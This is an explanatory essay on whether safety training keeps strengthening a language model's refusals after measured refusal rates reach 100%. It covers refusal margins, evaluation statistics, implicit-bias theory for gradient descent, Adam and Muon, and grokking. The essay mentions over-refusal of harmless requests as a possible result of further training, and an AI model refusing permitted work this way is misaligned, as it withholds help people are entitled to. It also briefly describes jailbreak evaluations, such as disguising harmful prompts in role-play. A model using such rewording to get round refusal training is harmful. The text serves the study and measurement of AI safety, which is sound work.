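# Whether safety training keeps strengthening refusal after measured refusal rates reach their ceiling

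## What a refusal rate of 100% leaves unmeasured

Large language models first learn to continue passages of text by training on very large amounts of it. A model with only this training may continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to decline requests that could help someone do harm. They check the result with a refusal rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model refuses. Current models often score 100% or very close to it. The refusal rate has then reached its ceiling and can no longer rise, but safety training may well continue.

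It is an open question what further training does to a model that already refuses 100% of harmful test prompts. The refusal rate measures outcomes on those particular prompts, but developers mostly care about the model's safety disposition, which is its tendency to refuse or avoid harm across circumstances, including untested ones. More training might strengthen that tendency or leave it unchanged. It might also produce over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. The measured refusal rate could stay at 100% in any of these cases.

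### How models learn to refuse

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. People, or another model, write a refusal for each harmful prompt in a training set, and training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those refusals more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a refusal made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The calculation includes no harmful answers, so compliance becomes less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one.

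Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, here a refusal $y_w$ and a harmful answer $y_l$. A frozen copy of the model serves as a reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer picks. The refusal has to gain on the harmful answer relative to where the two started. Oddly, the probability of that exact refusal can fall during DPO, provided the harmful answer's falls further.

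Group-based reinforcement learning needs no written answers, because the model produces several answers to each prompt itself. A grader scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the usual example, each answer's weight is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six answers out of eight refuse and score 1 while two comply and score 0, each refusal gets a weight of about +0.58 and each compliant answer about −1.73. Developers can combine all three methods, and in each the push towards refusal weakens as the model comes to refuse reliably, though for different reasons.

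### How evaluators count refusals

To measure a refusal rate, evaluators send the model harmful prompts and have a judge, often another language model, label each answer. Evaluations differ in what the label covers. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the document on abilities and risks that accompanies a release) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. It reports a "harmless response rate", which is the share of harmful prompts to which the answer did not facilitate the harm. A safe redirection therefore counts as well as a flat refusal, and an answer that opens with a refusal can still fail. In one test, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading was deliberately conservative and flagged many answers like this.

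The attack success rate, by contrast, is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round refusal training). An attacker takes a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse and alters it, for instance by putting it in a role-play. The judge then gives a yes-or-no verdict by comparing the model's answer with the original prompt rather than the altered one, which may disguise what the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues object that this single success rate does not show, among other things, whether an attack works again when repeated.

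A measured refusal rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The multi-turn jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the attacker *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them.

### A test at its ceiling

Anthropic's election test is a current example of the ceiling. It contains 300 prompts that violate the company's usage policy, modelled on patterns in real use, and 300 harmless ones. According to the September card, Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all responded harmlessly to all 300 harmful prompts, and Mythos 5.1 failed on one, for a rate of 99.67%. There was already little room for improvement in April 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had responded appropriately to all 600 prompts and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later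 in September, again reports election results within the margin of error of Opus 5's.

Safety-trained models reach the ceiling on only some topics. Across all 16 policy areas that Anthropic tests with single prompts, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before a conversation) and 99.53% with the one used on claude.ai. The weights were the same both times, so the system prompt alone raised the score by almost five points. These scores also come from finished models, so they don't show what training does after a model reaches the ceiling. Measuring that would require checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

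If a model fails on a fraction $f$ of prompts of this kind, its chance of getting through 300 independent prompts without a failure is $(1-f)^{300}$, which stays above 5% until $f$ reaches about 1%. A perfect score therefore excludes, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%, and a single failure raises that bound only to about 1.6%. Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.66 percentage points for Mythos 5.1's one failure and none for the perfect scores. The usual formula calculates the margin from the spread of the observed results, so it returns zero when every result is the same. Without a stated margin, readers could mistake the perfect scores for exact measurements.

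Comparing two very reliable models is even harder. The figures in the table hold if a model refuses every prompt with the same probability. The second column gives the log-odds of refusing, which are explained below.

| Probability of refusing | Log-odds of refusing (nats) | Chance of 300 out of 300 | Average prompts per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 5% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 74% | 1,000 |
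| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 97% | 10,000 |
| 0.99999 | 11.5 | 99.7% | 100,000 |

A model that refuses with probability 0.999 fails a hundred times as often as one that refuses with probability 0.99999, but both will usually score 100%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from the more reliable model, an evaluator would need about 300,000 prompts, or a way to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur. The difference matters in practice because someone who submits the same request 1,000 times, with an independent answer each time, has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the first model and a 1% chance from the second.

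Real models are more likely to refuse some prompts than others, so the average can mislead here too. A model that refuses 299 of the prompts with probability 0.99999 and the last one with probability 0.7 scores 100% about 70% of the time. The model in the table that refuses every prompt with probability 0.999 scores 100% roughly as often, but the first model's weakness is concentrated in a single prompt that an attacker could find and use.

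Judges also make mistakes, and near the ceiling they can make as many as the model does. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi noticed some decline in the harmlessness scores of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's next model in that line, and suspected, without measuring it, that in many of the disputed cases the model was right and the grading rubric was wrong. When two models differ by one prompt in 300, one wrong verdict can account for the whole difference.

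Developers have mostly responded with harder tests. OpenAI describes its earlier standard evaluations as "relatively saturated" and now reports results on conversations built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Scores on these tests differ between models again, but because the prompts are different, they can't show whether a model's refusal of the old prompts has strengthened since its score reached the ceiling.

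### The refusal margin

A quantity that can go on rising is the refusal margin, the log-odds of refusing over complying on a given prompt:

$$m(x) = \ln\frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{P(\text{comply} \mid x)}.$$

The margin is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. At zero, refusing and complying are equally likely, and each additional 2.3 nats makes the odds of refusing ten times as high. If refusing and complying are the only possibilities, statisticians call the margin the logit of the refusal probability. Machine-learning researchers use "logit" for the raw score that a model assigns to each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The two meanings are related because the log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their raw scores.

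Computing the margin exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible refusal and every possible harmful answer. Researchers usually approximate it from the first tokens of the answer, by comparing openings such as "I can't" and "Sure". This is a rough method that would count the injection answer above as a refusal. If a model reasons before it answers, the first tokens of the answer also depend on the reasoning, so the same prompt can give a different value on each run.

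Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give some idea of how rough this measure is. At each step of an answer, they subtracted the average logit of tokens typical of refusal from that of tokens typical of compliance, so their margin has the opposite sign to the one used here. They tested four open safety-trained models under three kinds of jailbreak. Averaged over the first five tokens, the margin was higher for a randomly chosen successful attack than for a randomly chosen failed one 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The opening of an answer therefore helps predict the outcome but does not determine it. They also warn against comparing raw values between models, and they designed their method for attacks that succeed fairly often, not for models that almost never fail.

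A margin can also grow merely because the logits are scaled up. Suppose training only multiplied all of a model's logits by 1.67. In a choice between two tokens, a margin of 6.9 nats would become 11.5, and chance failures would become a hundred times rarer. But the model would be no more resistant to rewording. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a margin's sign, so any rewording that pushed the margin below zero before would still do so.

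For this reason theorists prefer the normalised margin, which is the margin divided by the size of the weights or of the logits. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, dividing by the size of the weights gives the distance from an example to that boundary. Language models have no equally natural divisor. Some of their layers rescale their inputs, so the output does not grow in fixed proportion to the weights, and whether a normalised margin has grown may depend on the divisor chosen.

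### What "stronger" can mean

Most directly, a stronger refusal means a larger margin on the same prompts. It can also mean more resistance to altered prompts, to later fine-tuning that erodes refusal, or to changes a researcher makes to the model's internal activity while it runs. People also call a model's refusal stronger when it covers new kinds of harmful request. That broader coverage is often welcome, but a model can gain it without refusing any kind of request more firmly. The question of whether training past the ceiling strengthens refusal therefore concerns margin and resistance.

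Adversarial tests already reveal differences between models that plain prompts do not. Anthropic found that the five models that scored 99.67% or 100% on single prompts about elections behaved appropriately in only 88% to 93% of longer conversations on the topic, in which a simulated user tried to steer them towards harm. Part of that gap may come from the grading, because the conversations have a separate rubric. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness, so the result is not evidence that more of the same refusal training would have had this effect.

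A model's refusals can lack breadth even when it scores very well on ordinary chat. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests with a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt. In Claude Code, where the model works as a programming agent, it refused 84.3% of malicious requests, including requests to write malware. The requests and the setting both differ from those in the chat test, so training that raised the lower figure might not increase the margin on the chat prompts. Breadth and resistance sometimes overlap, though, since a request for malware in the middle of a coding job is partly a new kind of request and partly an old one in disguise.

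### Four views

There are four hypotheses about what happens after refusal rates reach their ceiling. The first is that the refusal margin keeps growing, because gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, tends to keep separating the training classes after every example is classified correctly. The second is that long training eventually replaces a shallow way of producing refusals with one that holds up better under attack. The third is that the model learns almost nothing more about refusal once it refuses consistently, because training has little left to correct. The fourth is that the model keeps changing, but refusal becomes broader rather than stronger, which would probably increase over-refusal. Hardly anyone has defended any of these as a claim about safety training. Most are inferred from results on other questions, many of which involve simpler models or tasks unrelated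 to refusal.

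## The view that the refusal margin keeps growing

When a classifier labels every training example correctly, its error rate on those examples cannot fall further. But the training loss is still above zero, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. Theorists have shown that, under certain conditions, the weights move towards the solution that separates the training classes most widely, a tendency called the max-margin bias. This happens even though the loss contains no term that rewards wide separation. A model that refuses every harmful prompt in its training set is in a similar position, with refusing and complying as the two classes, so its refusal margin might keep growing too. This is an inference, because the results come from linear classifiers and fairly small networks, and none of the researchers measured refusal.

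### The theorem for linear classifiers

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved the central result for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). A linear classifier multiplies an input $x_n$ by a vector of weights $w$ and picks a class from the sign of the product. If the correct label $y_n$ is +1 or −1, the margin on that example is $m_n = y_n w^\top x_n$, which is positive when the classifier is right. Training minimises a loss, such as $\ln(1+e^{-m_n})$, summed over all examples. When the choice is between refusing and complying, $m_n$ is the log-odds of the correct choice, and this loss is the negative log of its probability.

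The theorem needs three conditions. The data must be separable, meaning that some $w$ gives every example a positive margin. The loss must fall off exponentially as the margin grows, as the logistic loss does. And the step size must be fixed and small enough. After $t$ steps, from any starting point, the weights are then

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\ln t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n w^\top x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n.$$

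Here $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. It also separates the classes most widely, since dividing by a smaller length gives a larger normalised margin. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than $\ln\ln t$ for the rest. The first term therefore eventually dominates, and the direction of $w(t)$ converges to that of $\hat{w}$.

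### Why the weights end up there

The proof first shows that the loss has no minimum at any finite $w$. Whatever the current weights are, adding a small positive multiple of a weight vector that separates the data raises every margin and so lowers the loss on every example. Gradient descent on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero, but here the gradient can approach zero only if every margin goes to infinity, so the weights must grow without limit.

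The direction in which the weights grow depends on which examples supply the gradient. An example with a large margin $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to about $e^{-m}$. If two examples of similar size have margins of 5 and 10, the one with the smaller margin contributes about 150 times as much. If the weights then double in length without changing direction, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary, known as support vectors, come to supply nearly all of the gradient. The weights end up as a sum of support vectors, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative coefficient. When this sum is rescaled so that the smallest margin is 1, it satisfies the conditions that define $\hat{w}$.

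The logarithm comes from the same exponential. If the nearest examples have a margin of about $\ln t$ at step $t$, their pull is about $e^{-\ln t} = 1/t$, and these pulls add up to about $\ln t$ over $t$ steps.

### How fast the margin grows

For one example of length 1, with a step size of 1 and a starting margin of zero, each step adds about $e^{-m}$ to the margin $m$. So $e^m$ rises by about 1 per step, and the margin after $t$ steps is roughly $\ln t$.

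| Steps | Raw margin (nats) | Odds of failing | Remaining gap in the normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 to 1,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1 to 10,000 | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 50% |

Training ten times as long adds 2.3 nats to the refusal margin and cuts the odds of failure on a trained example about tenfold. Each such gain takes more training than the last. A model with a margin of 6.9 nats gains only 0.7 from another 1,000 steps and needs about 9,000 steps to gain 2.3.

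The last column, for a dataset with several examples, shows the gap between the normalised margin and its maximum, relative to the gap at 1,000 steps. Soudry and colleagues proved that the loss falls as $1/t$ but that this gap shrinks only as $1/\ln t$. Increasing training from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 doubles the raw margin but only halves the gap. Most of the late growth in the raw margin therefore comes from the weight vector getting longer, which doesn't change which inputs a linear classifier gets right.

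Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 4,000 passes through the data (epochs). The classifier behaved much as the theorem would suggest, even though it isn't a linear model. Training error had reached zero by epoch 2,000. Over the next 2,000 epochs, the length of the last layer's weights still grew from 25.9 to 27.5, but the error on held-out images fell only from 8.92% to 8.9%.

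### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The theorem does not apply directly to a deep network, because the network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the argument to networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms have this property, and $L$ is then the number of layers. Since the output grows with the $L$th power of the weights, the natural normalised margin is the smallest margin divided by $\|w\|^L$.

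Lyu and Li proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never falls, and the gap between the smoothed and exact versions vanishes. The length of the weights grows as $(\ln t)^{1/L}$. The raw margin scales with that length to the power $L$, so it still grows on the order of $\ln t$ at any depth. Depth does weaken the guarantee about which direction the weights approach. That direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, but a deep network can have many such directions, some with much narrower separation than the best.

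Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its normalised margin kept rising after the network had fitted the data, but had reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, to make up for the shrinking gradient, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. So gradient descent can widen the margin much faster than it does by default, given a learning-rate schedule designed to do so.

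Language models break the scaling rule in several places. One is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. If the layer's output scales with its weights but the added input does not, the sum no longer scales by a single power. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, showed that if the deviation from exact scaling grows more slowly than the output itself, the normalised margin still rises almost steadily and the rates are the same as Lyu and Li's. Their starting condition is stricter, since training must first bring the loss below a threshold that depends on how far the network deviates. Residual connections and many smoother activation functions meet the limit on deviation, but a proof for a language model would also have to show that its attention and normalisation layers do.

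### Several acceptable next words

The theorem also assumes that each training example has one correct label, but in ordinary text many different words can follow the same context. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed this case for a model that turns each context into a fixed vector and trains only the final layer, which converts the vector into a score for each token. The difference in scores between two tokens that both follow a context in the training data settles at a finite value, the log-odds of their frequencies, while the difference between a token that follows the context and one that never does keeps growing, in a direction that maximises a suitably redefined margin.

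For refusals, therefore, growth depends on how clean the training data are. Suppose that 70% of the refusals to one prompt begin with "I can't" and 30% with "I'm sorry". The gap between those openings would settle at $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 nats, however long training lasted. The gap between either of them and "Sure" would keep growing if no answer to the prompt ever began with "Sure". But if one answer in 1,000 did, perhaps through a labelling mistake, the log-odds of a refusing opening over "Sure" would settle at about 6.9 nats.

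In supervised fine-tuning, each harmful prompt often has only one written refusal, which is close to the one-label setting where the margin keeps growing. Safety data may therefore fit the theorem better than ordinary text does. But Thrampoulidis held the context vectors fixed, and fine-tuning normally changes them. Two prompts that differ only in wording may then have nearly the same vector. If the prompts have different answers, the model needs very large weights to separate them, or cannot separate them at all.

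### Adam, AdamW and Muon

Most developers train language models with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. Adam sets the step for each weight by dividing a running average of its recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If all the gradients shrink together, this ratio shrinks much less, so Adam can keep taking sizeable steps after those of gradient descent would have become very small. This affects both how fast the margin grows and which kind of margin grows.

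*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) analyses linear classifiers trained with a gradually falling learning rate. Adam converges to the solution with the widest margin relative to the largest single weight (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), while gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the ordinary Euclidean length of the weights. Adam also converges faster. Its loss falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates, so if the rate declines as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the guaranteed margin grows roughly as $\sqrt{t}$. Ten times as much training then multiplies the guaranteed margin by about three, while under gradient descent it would add only 2.3 nats.

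Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the $\ell_\infty$ result to deep networks, assuming the direction of the weights converges. But their proof requires the learning rate to fall faster than $t^{1/L-1}$. This bound is about $t^{-0.67}$ for three layers and approaches $1/t$ as networks get deeper.

In a later paper, *Watch Your Step* (November 2026), Gronich and Vardi removed that restriction and considered constant and slowly falling learning rates, which are more common in practice. With these rates, the negative logarithm of the loss, which tracks the smallest raw margin, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The slope is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\beta_2$, where $\beta_2$ is the setting that controls how slowly Adam's average of squared gradients fades. At the usual default of 0.999, the margin gains about 0.0005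 nats per step, so gaining 2.3 nats takes about 4,600 steps whatever the starting margin. At 0.95, it would take about 90. The average of squared gradients determines this rate because it cannot fade faster than $\beta_2$ allows. If the gradient shrinks faster than the square root of that average, the steps become small and the gradient's decline slows until the two shrink at the same rate.

Research on Adam provides the best support in the literature for rapid growth of the raw margin, but it weakens the claim that this growth means better separation. Gronich and Vardi proved that, for deep linear networks trained with a constant learning rate, there is no single norm whose margin Adam maximises in every run. Large gradients early in training determine how strongly Adam scales each weight's later steps, so two runs on the same data can converge to different solutions. Adam still widens a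 kind of margin, but the definition of that margin depends on the run.

They also trained three-layer networks to tell even digits from odd ones in 1,024 MNIST images. The $\ell_\infty$ margin was largest when the learning rate fell quickly. When the rate was constant or almost constant, the loss fell much faster late in training, but the $\ell_\infty$ margin was small and shrinking. A model's raw margin can therefore rise while one reasonable normalised margin falls.

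Most of these proofs set to zero a tiny constant, typically $10^{-8}$, that Adam's formula includes to prevent division by zero. Zhang and colleagues defended this by arguing that people seldom train until the gradients are that small. A large model that already refuses reliably might be an exception. If its whole gradient has a length of 0.001 and spreads evenly over a billion weights, each weight's share is only about $3\times10^{-8}$. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent and the slow logarithmic growth returns. Adam's solution can also depend on batching. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, constructed datasets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean solution if it processes one example at a time but favours the $\ell_\infty$ solution if it processes all of them together.

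AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, adds weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that if AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a fixed limit on the size of the largest weight. The raw margin cannot grow forever when the weights are bounded.

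Muon, a newer optimiser for large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the update to be about equally large in every direction. An idealised Muon, which equalises those sizes exactly, maximises a margin based on the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any input. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, studied the version used in practice, which approximates the equalising step with five rounds of a polynomial formula and adds a small constant for stability. On separable data with a linear classifier, that version converges to the same solution as gradient descent, with the same $\ln t$ growth. When the gradient is much smaller than the constant, Muon's update is almost exactly a gradient descent update with a different step size.

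How soon this happens in practice is less clear. For unit-length inputs and Muon's default constant, Wu and colleagues' proof requires a step size below about $10^{-9}$, even without momentum, and real training runs use far larger steps. The proof also leaves out weight decay.

### Where safety fine-tuning departs from the theory

Separability is probably the least troublesome assumption, because a model with billions of weights can usually fit a few thousand or even a few million refusals. The assumption becomes doubtful when the data contain contradictory answers to almost identical requests. It has no clear meaning in group-based reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training answers and these change as it learns. Direct preference optimisation applies a logistic loss to the model's change relative to a reference model, so the margin in its loss is different from the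 refusal margin.

Weight decay is a more serious obstacle. In the one-example case, suppose decay contributes $-\lambda m$ to each step. Growth stops when $e^{-m} = \lambda m$, which for $\lambda = 0.0001$ happens at a margin of about 7.2 nats. Making the decay a hundred times weaker raises the limit to only 11.4 nats. Soudry and colleagues note that lasting regularisation of this kind generally prevents a max-margin solution, so decay changes the direction of the weights as well as their length. A short run may never get near the limit, in which case decay would hardly matter.

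Short training runs are another problem for this view. Lyu and Li needed thousands of epochs to see slow growth on handwritten digits, whereas fine-tuning usually makes a few passes through its data with a learning rate that falls towards zero. When the learning rate changes during gradient descent, the $t$ in $\ln t$ is roughly the sum of the learning rates so far, so the last steps of fine-tuning add little to it.

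The starting weights also matter because $\hat{w}\ln t$ grows so slowly. The linear theorem holds from any initial weights because this term eventually outgrows them, but a pretrained model starts with weights that are already large. If the starting weights had a length of 100 and $\hat{w}$ had a length of 1, gradient descent would need about $e^{100}$, or $10^{43}$, steps for the learned part to match them in length. In any realistic run, the solution would still depend mainly on pretraining. The raw margin on trained prompts could still grow, since that takes only a small change to the weights in the right direction.

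Many developers do not update all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that the model adds to them. Scaling up those matrices does not scale the whole output, because the original weights stay fixed. The work of Cai and colleagues suggests that training can still maximise a margin despite a fixed offset, but that margin would be relative to the size of the added matrices and might not be wide for the model as a whole.

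### What the theory predicts for refusal

In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) describes the observable sign of max-margin bias as a normalised margin, measured in the features that feed the final layer, that keeps rising after training error reaches zero. Researchers could look for this in a large model's refusals by comparing checkpoints saved after the refusal rate reaches its ceiling. If the theory carries over, the raw margin on harmful training prompts should rise too, by about 2.3 nats per tenfold increase in steps if the optimiser behaves like gradient descent, and at a steadier pace if it behaves like Adam with a constant learning rate. Prompts farther from the boundary should gain more, so one twice as far away as the nearest would gain 4.6 nats when the nearest gains 2.3. On harmless training prompts that the model answers, the log-odds of refusing should fall, because training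 pushes both classes away from the boundary. A rise in refusals of those harmless prompts would count against the theory.

These predictions concern prompts in the training set. For new prompts of the same kind, Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, derived an upper bound on the error rate of linear classifiers, ignoring logarithmic factors:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2 T} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2 n},$$

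where $T$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of training examples and $\gamma$ the width of the separation. The bound falls as training proceeds, but only until the number of steps is about equal to the number of examples. After that the second term dominates, and more steps on the same data no longer improve the guarantee. A particular classifier may still get better, as the one trained on CIFAR-10 did very slightly.

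Longer training can make a classifier more confident in its mistakes. Soudry and colleagues showed that if the max-margin solution misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises in proportion to $\ln t$, because the weights keep growing. Their image classifier's validation loss rose from 0.77 at epoch 400 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000, although it made slightly fewer mistakes. If refusal works similarly, longer training could make a model almost always answer a harmful prompt that it previously refused some of the time.

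Jailbreaks are a harder case than new prompts of the same kind, because Shamir's bound assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and an attacker searches for inputs that don't. The theorem guarantees that the boundary ends up as far as possible from the harmful and harmless prompts in the training set, but it doesn't limit how many rewordings of those prompts lie on the other side.

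## The view that training reorganises the model after a delay

If max-margin bias carries over to refusal, training past the ceiling widens a separation that the model has already found. Long training might also eventually replace the mechanism that produces refusals. A model might first learn to refuse by matching the wording of its training prompts, and only much later by recognising what a request would help someone do. The refusal rate on ordinary prompts could be 100% under both mechanisms, but a jailbreak that changes the wording would defeat only the first. The best evidence that the mechanism can change while the score stays flat comes from small networks that learn arithmetic, and none of the main experiments behind this view measured refusal.

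### Grokking in modular arithmetic

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a model has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first demonstrated it with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers had about 400,000 parameters and learned equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations containing it.

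In the best-known run, a network trained on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of them right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps, but was close to perfect by about step 1,000,000. The loss on these unseen equations rose for most of those 100,000 steps, which would normally be a reason to stop training.

The length of the delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the network had to combine permutations of five objects and trained on 25% to 30% of the examples, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose more or less together. A long flat stretch does not guarantee later improvement, because on some tasks the network never generalised. With one cubic formula, it only memorised its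 training examples, even when they made up 95% of the total.

### How a general rule replaced memorised answers

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changes inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted those pairs quickly but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add the rest.

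From the weights, they recovered the method that the trained network uses:

1. It turns each number $a$ into a point on a circle, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$.
2. It combines the points for $a$ and $b$ with the standard trigonometric identities, which gives $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$.
3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

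With a single value of $k$, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five values of $k$, which widens the gap because each value gives high scores to different wrong answers. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, accuracy dropped to chance, but removing all the others improved performance slightly.

The researchers knew the network's general method, so they could track it during training. They calculated one loss with only the five key frequencies left in, to see how well the general method worked alone, and another with those frequencies removed, to see how far the network depended on them. Both measures moved steadily well before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then developed the general method alongside this memorised solution. At that stage, according to a summary of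 this work in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), "noise" from the memorised solution was still spoiling the general method's answers to new problems. Test accuracy then jumped as weight decay removed the memorised solution.

Weight decay favours the general method because it gets the same result with smaller weights. Once both solutions give the right answers on the training pairs, shrinking either barely affects the loss. But memorising needs larger weights because it takes separate information for each of about 3,800 pairs, whereas the general method is the same for all of them.

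He, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a simpler, two-layer network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They describe memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay prunes leftover noise and refines the useful features. Each neuron starts with several competing frequencies and ends up with the one that has the best combination of initial size and alignment between the neuron's input and output weights. Individual neurons still give noisy answers, but the errors cancel when the network adds the answers together.

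In these networks, training accuracy stayed at 100% while one mechanism replaced another, so a refusal rate could plausibly also stay level while a model changes thoroughly inside.

### What determines the delay

Researchers disagree about how much of the delay comes from weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation, but Power and colleagues observed it in a million-step run without weight decay. In Power and colleagues' other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most alternatives.

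Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show with a deliberately simple model how grokking can happen either way. Each input contains one core feature, which gives the correct label exactly but has a small size $\varepsilon$. It also contains many random nuisance features, which say nothing about the label but can match it by chance in a finite training set. The model fits the nuisance features quickly. After that, the weight on the core feature, $\theta$, follows approximately

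$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon q\,\theta(1-\theta) - 2\lambda\theta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and $q$ is the share of the variation in the training labels that the nuisance features cannot explain. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to $\theta$ itself, which starts near zero. Without weight decay, halving $\varepsilon$ or $q$ doubles the delay.

Too much weight decay prevents generalisation, because $\theta$ shrinks to zero if $\lambda$ exceeds $\varepsilon q$. In simulations with 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a weight decay of 0.001 kept the model from reaching 95% test accuracy. With a core feature ten times larger, the model reached 95% at every level of weight decay tested.

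The model also fails when it has more nuisance features than examples. The nuisance features can then fit every training label, so $q$ is zero and nothing increases $\theta$. A large language model can draw on many superficial features of wording, and if these perfectly separate harmful from harmless training prompts, it too could fail to ever learn a more general rule. But Gning and Dohmatob used a squared loss, which is zero once the fit is perfect. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so training would still push the model somewhat towards the core feature.

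The length of the delay may also depend on the optimiser. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, attribute the delay to gradient descent moving much faster in some directions than in others. In a small example where the useful direction has variance $v$, the plateau lasts on the order of $1/v$ steps if the starting weights are large and $\ln(1/v)$ steps if they are small. For $v = 0.0001$, these are roughly 10,000 steps and 9 steps, ignoring constants. When they modified gradient descent to move equally fast in every direction, networks learned modular addition after only a few passes through the data. The idealised form of Muon equalises its updates in much the same way, so models trained with Muon might show a shorter delay or none.

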